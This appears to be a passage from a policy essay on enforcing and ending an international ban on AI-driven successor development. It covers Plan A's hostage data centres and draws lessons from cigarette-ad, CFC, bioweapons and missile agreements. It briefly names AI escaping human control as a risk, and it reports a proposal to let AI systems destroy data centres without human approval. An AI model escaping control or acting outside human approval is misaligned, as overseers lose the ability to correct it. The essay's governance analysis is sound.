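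Force can stop a programme, but it risks war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear strategy in which countries sabotage the AI projects of any rival that tries to dominate the field alone. This could support a ban or replace one. The threat is credible only if the country making it fears its rival's AI more than retaliation, and it is least credible against a small or ambiguous violation.

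| Response | Cost to the party that carries it out | When the threat is credible |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and prison terms | Small | Against a company at home, if its government wants to enforce the ban |
| Switching off chips | Small at home, but very large if a foreign rival can do the same in return | At home, once the chips exist; doubtful between countries |
| Sanctions | Lost trade | Often, but they may not outweigh the gain from cheating |
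| Resumed development | The danger of racing | If racing is better than waiting while the cheater advances |
| Force | Possible war | Only against a violation that a country fears more than war |

Fines and control over chips may be enough to make cheating unprofitable for companies in the same country. Between countries, carrying out any strong threat would also hurt the country that made it. The most detailed attempt to solve that problem is a plan for each side to hold the other's data centres hostage.

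### Plan A and its hostage data centres

In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this strategy, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author contributed to the scenario, explains that the two countries would trace about 98.5% of existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides audit. Other countries join later in the scenario.

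The plan lets both countries keep building data centres while limiting what anyone does in them. As in Gan's game, this makes a breakdown of the deal more dangerous each year. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gives an example in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. If the countries were a year away from superintelligence when they made the deal in 2029, they might be only a month away by 2033.

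His remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", which would let each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. In one version, American chips need a regular code from China to keep working, and Chinese chips need one from the United States. A cruder version, which is harder to hack, has each country build its new data centres within its rival's reach, with American ones in Mongolia, say, and Chinese ones in Canada. The rival could then seize them, whereas firing missiles at sites near Washington might start a world war.

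Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* that the chips would make an intelligence explosion much faster if the ban broke down. As he reads the plan, total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. An explosion that would otherwise take a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. If detecting a violation and destroying the chips took several days, the response might come too late. The cheater could also copy its new models elsewhere before losing its data centres.

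Davidson worries most that the wronged country would choose not to respond. Fear of retaliation deters a nuclear attack, but under Plan A it would also deter the punishment. If the United States cheated, China would know that destroying American data centres meant losing its own and much of its economy. It would also fall further behind. Davidson estimates that China would have about half as much computing power as the United States under the plan, but only a tenth as much if both lost their hostage data centres and fell back on their older chips.

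Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the high cost of destroying data centres is deliberate, because neither country should be able to threaten the other's over an ordinary trade dispute. A country would destroy them only as a last resort, to prevent something it feared even more. For smaller violations, governments would use tariffs, export controls and other diplomatic pressure. Plan A would also publish research logs in real time, so that other companies and governments could object long before a violation became decisive.

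That answers the worry that countries would misuse the threat, but it doesn't fully answer Davidson's objection. The threat remains credible only while both governments believe that a secret intelligence explosion would be worse than an economic collapse. A new president, a few years without an accident, or uncertainty about whether a violation had happened could weaken that belief. Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat credible, but a false alarm could then wreck much of the world economy.

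Davidson also suggests that developers stop adding chips and let capabilities grow slowly through better methods. In Gan's model, this would stop the response window from shrinking. But Davidson concedes that better methods leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that larger models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than smaller ones whose reasoning they can't. Limiting the growth of research computing power still looks attractive for a ban on AI-built successors, because it keeps the other penalties from becoming obsolete.

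Plan A would miss about 1.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo argues that people who expect a secret project to need much less time should be even more alarmed about the present, because if a small hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the largest companies could do it in months.

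### How a ban loosens or stops

A ban needs a planned end partly because the threats that enforce it weaken over time. Astral Codex Ten also says that political agreements tend to fall apart, secret projects slowly advance, and better chips and methods bring dangerous AI within reach of smaller groups. For these reasons, the AI Futures Project seeks a solution within a decade or two instead of an indefinite pause.

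Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none that specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. He judges possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI by how accurately they track the danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether they have worked before.

A fixed end date for the ban is easy to verify and familiar to governments, but it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe. Ending the ban based on progress in safety research would track the danger best, but that progress is harder to judge. A council of experts could decide when researchers had made enough progress, though governments might disagree with it about which risks matter most. The absence of accidents is easier to observe, but systems that are safe under a ban might not be safe without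 one. Someone who wanted the ban to last could also cause an accident on purpose.

Finke proposes postponing the decision. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also withdraw because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre has taken to build. Notice helps deterrence because the other countries can respond to an open exit at once.

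The five-year term creates two problems. It is more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example, so the parties would probably have to review their inspections and penalties every year. A known end date also weakens the threat of resumed racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, the threat of racing afterward can't deter cheating in the last round, because everyone will be free to race then anyway. If both sides expect cheating in the last round, the threat also fails in the round before, and so on back to the first. A stag hunt doesn't have this second problem, because neither side gains by cheating on a rival that complies.

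If the ban lapses when the parties can't agree, a country that wants to race can refuse every proposed condition and wait. If it continues, a country that benefits from it can block any relaxation. Finke suggests that agreement among a designated subset of the parties could be enough to move to the next stage, which would reduce both problems, although the United States and China would probably each insist on being in the subset.

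Plan A loosens its limits in steps. From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate, and in the mid-2030s they pause when AI reaches about the level of the best human experts. They then use those systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more capable ones safe. Around 2040, once they are confident they have succeeded, they let development continue. A critique titled *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how each country could see and destroy the other's computing power, but has no procedures for making decisions. The plan needs procedures for deciding when the ceiling rises and who can object, and Finke's organisation could supply some of them.

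The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risks. Finke notes that the conditions for ending it include an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work. That condition is much harder to meet than the fixed term Finke proposes, and the treaty could outlast the inspections and penalties that support it.

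A freeze on the models that companies may use for AI research could loosen in the same way as Plan A's ceiling. The regulator would approve a slightly more capable model, monitor it for several months and then decide whether to approve the next. Each step would be small enough to reverse, and a developer caught cheating could lose access to the newly approved model while its rivals kept theirs. The rivals would lose nothing by imposing that penalty, so they would have a strong reason to do it.

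## Compare the design with earlier bans among rivals

Rivals have sometimes agreed to stop doing something that each wanted the others to stop. The results have varied, as four cases show: the American ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio, the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the Biological Weapons Convention, and the treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles. The cases can be compared by whether the rivals wanted the ban, whether they could see violations, what happened to violators and outsiders, and whether the ban lasted.

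*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) cites the last three as precedents for an AI treaty, as evidence that governments have done similar things before, not that doing it again would be easy.

### Cigarette advertising on television and radio

In July 1969, Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, told a Senate subcommittee that the nine American cigarette manufacturers were ready to take their commercials off the air. They would stop at the end of the year if the broadcasters agreed, and otherwise by September 1970, when their contracts expired. Time's *Tobacco* described this as close to unconditional surrender. According to Doron's *How Smoking Increased When TV Advertising of Cigarettes Was Banned*, their one condition was an antitrust exemption, because a joint withdrawal might count as collusion. AI developers who want to slow down together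 have the same legal problem.

Congress solved the cigarette companies' problem of restraining each other's advertising by banning cigarette ads on radio and television from January 2, 1971. Six owners of radio stations, not cigarette manufacturers, tried to overturn the ban in *Capital Broadcasting Company v. Mitchell* (1971), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

One explanation for the manufacturers' offer is that they were stuck in an advertising race. A Philip Morris executive said in 1971 that the main purpose of television commercials was to move smokers from one brand to another. If so, the companies' commercials largely cancelled each other out, but a company that stopped alone would lose customers. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) supports this explanation, finding that advertising had no significant effect on total demand but stimulated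 competition before the ban. In 1968, the brokerage Smith, Barney estimated that a ban that year would have raised earnings per share by about 25% at R. J. Reynolds and by more than 60% at two smaller companies.

The ban saved the companies money only briefly. According to their reports to the government, advertising spending fell by a fifth, from $315 million in 1970 to $252 million in 1971. But from 1970 to 1975, they raised their spending on newspaper advertising from $14 million to $104 million, and on billboards from $7 million to $84 million. Their total spending, including promotions, rose from $361 million in 1970 to $491 million in 1975. After inflation, that was about the same as before the ban, and by 1976 it was roughly a fifth more.

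The ban's effect on profits is less clear. Eckard (1991), in *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban*, found that the ban reduced competition among cigarette companies, which usually helps profits. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that smokers became more likely to stay with their usual brand, which also helps established companies. But share-price studies disagree about whether investors expected the companies to gain. Lamdin (1999), in *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results*, contradicts an earlier study that found a benefit. Wooster and Gallet (2005) estimate that anti-smoking policies between 1964 and 1971 cost the industry about $1.5 billion, but that total covers many measures besides the ban.

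The companies may instead have made the offer to get anti-smoking messages off the air. From 1967, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required stations that carried cigarette commercials to give free airtime to these messages. Between 1968 and 1970, the messages filled about $50 million worth of airtime a year, and cigarette consumption per person fell by an average of 2.6% a year. Once the commercials stopped, stations no longer had to carry the messages, and total sales rose by an average of 2.5% a year for the next five years. *Compromise or Capitulation?* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) argues that the messages had influenced people more than the commercials did, and that the industry wanted them gone. The FCC had also proposed its own ban on the commercials earlier in 1969, so the companies might have lost them even without the offer.

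The cigarette companies may have been trying to escape their critics more than each other, so the ban is weaker evidence than it first appears that rivals will accept a rule to escape a race. Anyone judging a request for an AI ban should check what else the law would end. Congress had already given the tobacco industry a hidden benefit in 1965, when the law that put health warnings on cigarette packets also stopped states and cities from restricting cigarette advertising. An AI ban that overrode stricter state laws would give developers a similar reason to support it.

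The ban on cigarette commercials has lasted for more than 50 years. Anyone with a television could notice a violation, and a station that broke the law risked losing the federal licence it needed to broadcast. One illegal commercial would also have done little harm. AI developers resemble the cigarette companies mainly in that there are few of them. Six firms sold over 99% of American cigarettes, and five companies lead American AI. But the public cannot see who directs a developer's research as it could see a commercial. The cigarette companies moved their advertising to newspapers and billboards, and AI developers would likewise put more effort into whatever a ban still allowed.

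### The Montreal Protocol

In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The ozone layer protects people from radiation that causes skin cancer, so every country stood to gain from the limits. But a country that stayed out could have kept making CFCs and attracted factories from countries that joined.

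The Montreal Protocol banned trade in CFCs, and in products containing them, between members and non-members. The economist Scott Barrett considers this the main incentive to join. His paper *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) explains that the threat was credible because members would benefit from carrying it out, since cutting off trade would keep production from moving to non-members. Countries believed the threat, so members never had to carry it out. Most threats that could enforce an AI ban between countries would hurt the country making them, so they are harder to believe.

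An example with invented numbers shows how joining can become self-enforcing. Suppose a country saves 3 by staying out, but would lose 10 if it could no longer trade in these products with anyone. If its trade is spread evenly across other countries, its loss from staying out is proportional to the share of them that have joined. When 20% have joined, it loses 2 and stays out, but when 40% have joined, it loses 4 and would rather join. Past the tipping point of 30%, each new member gives the remaining outsiders a stronger reason to join, and no member gains by leaving. The countries are then in a stag hunt, where each mainly needs to know that enough others will join. In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett said that countries want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute", and that the Paris accord doesn't provide it.

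Barrett also credits other features of the treaty. Poorer countries had later deadlines but had to reach the same limits, and richer countries paid their extra costs, which came to $2.27 billion by July 2007. The cuts were permanent, so companies could count on a market for replacements, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to supply it. Barrett describes these starting conditions as unusually favourable.

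*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the benefits exceeded the costs for most countries, and that some influential countries had reason to act even alone. In Conitzer's game, these countries would be players who hold back whatever their rivals do. Few AI developers are in that position, because those that were would already have stopped.

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol has been very good but not perfect. Russia missed its deadlines in the 1990s and changed course only after other countries offered money and threatened to restrict its trade. Emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, began to rise again around 2012. Scientists reported the increase in 2018 after measuring the air and later traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The ozone layer could tolerate a delay of about six years, whereas in Gan's example a country has about 12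 months to respond to a secret AI programme, and less as the pause goes on.

A ban on AI-built models would also struggle to copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. The Protocol's drafters had meant to ban trade in goods made using CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with the chemicals. Experts judged this impracticable, and the members never adopted it. AI-built models would raise the same difficulty, because a customs officer or customer can't tell by looking at a model whether people or AI directed the research behind it.

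Members would have to deny outsiders something easier to identify, such as advanced chips. Scher speculatively estimates that about three factories make the main processors for all of these chips, which would make their supply easier to control than the supply of CFCs was. The threat of cutting off chips would weaken as outsiders learned to make their own.

Developers also lack a good substitute for AI-driven successor development. Refrigerators still keep food cold with a replacement for CFCs, but researchers who use AI only as an assistant build better models more slowly, and developers are competing over speed. Far more money is also involved. Scher roughly estimates that the AI industry is about 30 times as large as the CFC market. Scher also compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock-market value of $4 trillion in August 2025, but this exaggerates the difference because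 it compares sales with the value of a company.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. The United States had already given up its own in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The Soviet Union signed too, so both superpowers officially supported the ban.

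The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself. The convention also defines the offence largely by purpose. Countries may keep dangerous germs for vaccines and other peaceful work, and the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon.

The Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines, and the programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a violation, but they had no right to send inspectors.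 Western governments began to understand the size of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The Soviet case is a bad sign for any ban that relies on whistleblowers. Suppose 1,000 people knew enough to expose the programme and one of them did so in 15 years. Each person then had about a 1 in 180,000 chance of coming forward in any month. The earlier example of whistleblowing at an AI company used 1 in 100. Soviet scientists faced severe punishment and could not freely leave the country, whereas an American researcher can resign and call a journalist. The Soviet figure is therefore probably too low for a company, but it may be closer for a secret government project.

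The lack of inspections also hurt the side that complied. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that until he visited the former American sites in 1991, he had believed the United States was running a similar programme. The United States had no established way to prove it had stopped, so Soviet scientists had reason to think they were only keeping up. In a stag hunt, where each side would rather hold back if the other does, that suspicion alone can restart a race.

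A ban on letting AI direct research would have the same weakness as the Biological Weapons Convention. A breach would depend on whether people or AI made the decisions, which computers and code do not show. Enforcement would be easier against AI companies than it was against the Soviet Union, because the main developers are well known and their own governments can search their offices. But most people regard biological weapons as abhorrent, and they offered little to a country that already had nuclear ones. AI earns its developers a great deal of money, and, as Scher notes, people do not yet universally see it as dangerous.

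### American and Soviet missile treaties

The United States and the Soviet Union had better results with missiles, partly because they learned what to count. Their first agreement to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, froze the number of launchers, which each side could count from satellites, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Both countries then continued the arms race by adding warheads to their missiles.

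The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country listed its missiles and where it kept them. Inspectors from each country checked the other's list and watched it destroy its missiles. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692.

A complete ban is easier to check than a limit, because finding even one missile after the deadline proves a violation. Missiles are also large, come from a few factories, and need launchers, crews and test flights. The hardest problem was that the Soviet Union could still make a longer-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived beside the factory at Votkinsk for years and checked what left it.

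The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads. Negotiators assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, so that inspectors could count missiles and multiply. Inspectors could also examine selected missiles to check that they carried no more than that number. The host country could cover the warheads, so inspectors could count them without learning how they worked. This avoided much of the conflict between openness and security that prevents other agreements.

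The countries could also tolerate some delay in detecting violations. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, thought inspections were good enough if they revealed a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. Because each side had thousands of warheads, a few hidden missiles made little difference. If one side cheated, the other could leave the treaty and rebuild its own forces, and neither would have gained much from a short head start.

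These treaties lasted a long time. START ran for its full 15 years. INF inspections ended in 2001, and the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile in 2014, then left the treaty in 2019. The end of inspections may have made cheating easier, but relations between the two countries had also worsened.

AI chips can also be counted, and they come from even fewer factories than missiles did. But a chip count has the same weakness as the launcher count of 1972, because a developer could use better methods to get more from each chip. A freeze on the models that companies may use for research comes closer to START, because a fingerprint lets an inspector identify a model without seeing its weights, much as the covers did for warheads. Cheating would be easier than it was with missiles, though, because a country needs a factory to make another missile, while anyone with a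 model's weights can copy them in minutes.

### What AI-driven successor development shares with them

| Ban | Few players? | Countable objects? | Could rivals tolerate one violation? | Was there a substitute? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarette commercials | Yes, six main companies | Yes, every broadcast | Yes | Newspapers and billboards | Yes, but advertising moved |
| CFCs | Many countries, but few large producers | Mostly | Yes, for years | Yes, often from the same companies | Yes, with some violations |
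| Biological weapons | Two main rivals and many other members | No | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons, for the superpowers | Not in the Soviet Union |
| American and Soviet missiles | Yes, two | Yes | Yes, a few missiles | Other nuclear weapons | For decades |
| AI-driven successor development | Five leading American companies and several Chinese ones | Chips, but not who directs the research | Possibly not | Human-led research with AI assistance, which is slower | – |

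A freeze on research models would improve two answers in the last row, because inspectors would have something to count and developers would keep the AI assistance they already have.

A single violation could be dangerous whichever act the ban prohibits. The earlier bans that held could all survive violations that went unnoticed for months or years, but one secret run of recursive self-improvement (RSI) might decide the race. An AI ban would therefore need much faster detection than any of those bans did, so it is risky to assume that inspections as good as START's would be enough.

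### The bans that never happened

These four cases probably make bans among rivals look easier than they are. Each one reached a law or treaty, and most attempts that fail before that point leave nothing to compare. Secret violations have a similar effect, since someone who drew up the table in 1985 would have had little proof that the Biological Weapons Convention was failing.

Gan points out that cooperation is easier when the rivals are few and share a large stake in the outcome, and that a pause between the two leading AI powers would have both advantages. The first attempt to control nuclear weapons had them too. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take control of dangerous nuclear work everywhere, with penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place, but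 the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The two countries never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

That is arguably closer to the present situation than START, because one side was ahead, the technology was new, and each side feared that the other would use the waiting time to gain an advantage. By the time they signed START, the superpowers had lived with nuclear weapons for more than 40 years. A leading AI country that offered to stop only after inspections had begun might get a similar answer from the country behind it.

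Rivals may also agree to ban only what they can already check. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union discussed ending all nuclear tests, but could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year and the Soviets offered three. In 1963, they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect each other's tests from a distance. Both went on testing underground for more than 25 years. AI negotiators could likewise agree to limit large training runs but not AI-driven research, because it is harder to detect.

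Climate negotiations offer the closest parallel to the developers' conditional promises. *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett, 2009) describes several leaders who promised cuts if others made them too, including Margaret Thatcher in 1990 and Japan's prime minister, Yukio Hatoyama, in 2009. In 1992 the European Community proposed an energy and carbon tax on condition that other rich countries adopted it, and dropped the idea when they refused. Barrett takes such offers as a sign that countries would gain by acting together, and their failure as a sign that enforcement is missing.

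The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, shows how a formal penalty can have no effect. A country that exceeded its emissions limit was supposed to make up the excess in the next period, plus 30%. But each country had to consent to its next limit, so it could insist on one generous enough to cancel out the penalty. Canada's emissions were 30% above its target in 2005, and its government gave up trying to meet the target.

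Barrett contrasts this with a trade dispute in which the injured party could impose the penalty itself, and the threat was enough. After the United States put illegal tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on products such as Florida citrus fruit, and President George W. Bush withdrew the American tariffs before the European ones took effect. An AI ban would be more likely to deter developers if rivals or a regulator could penalize a violator without its consent.
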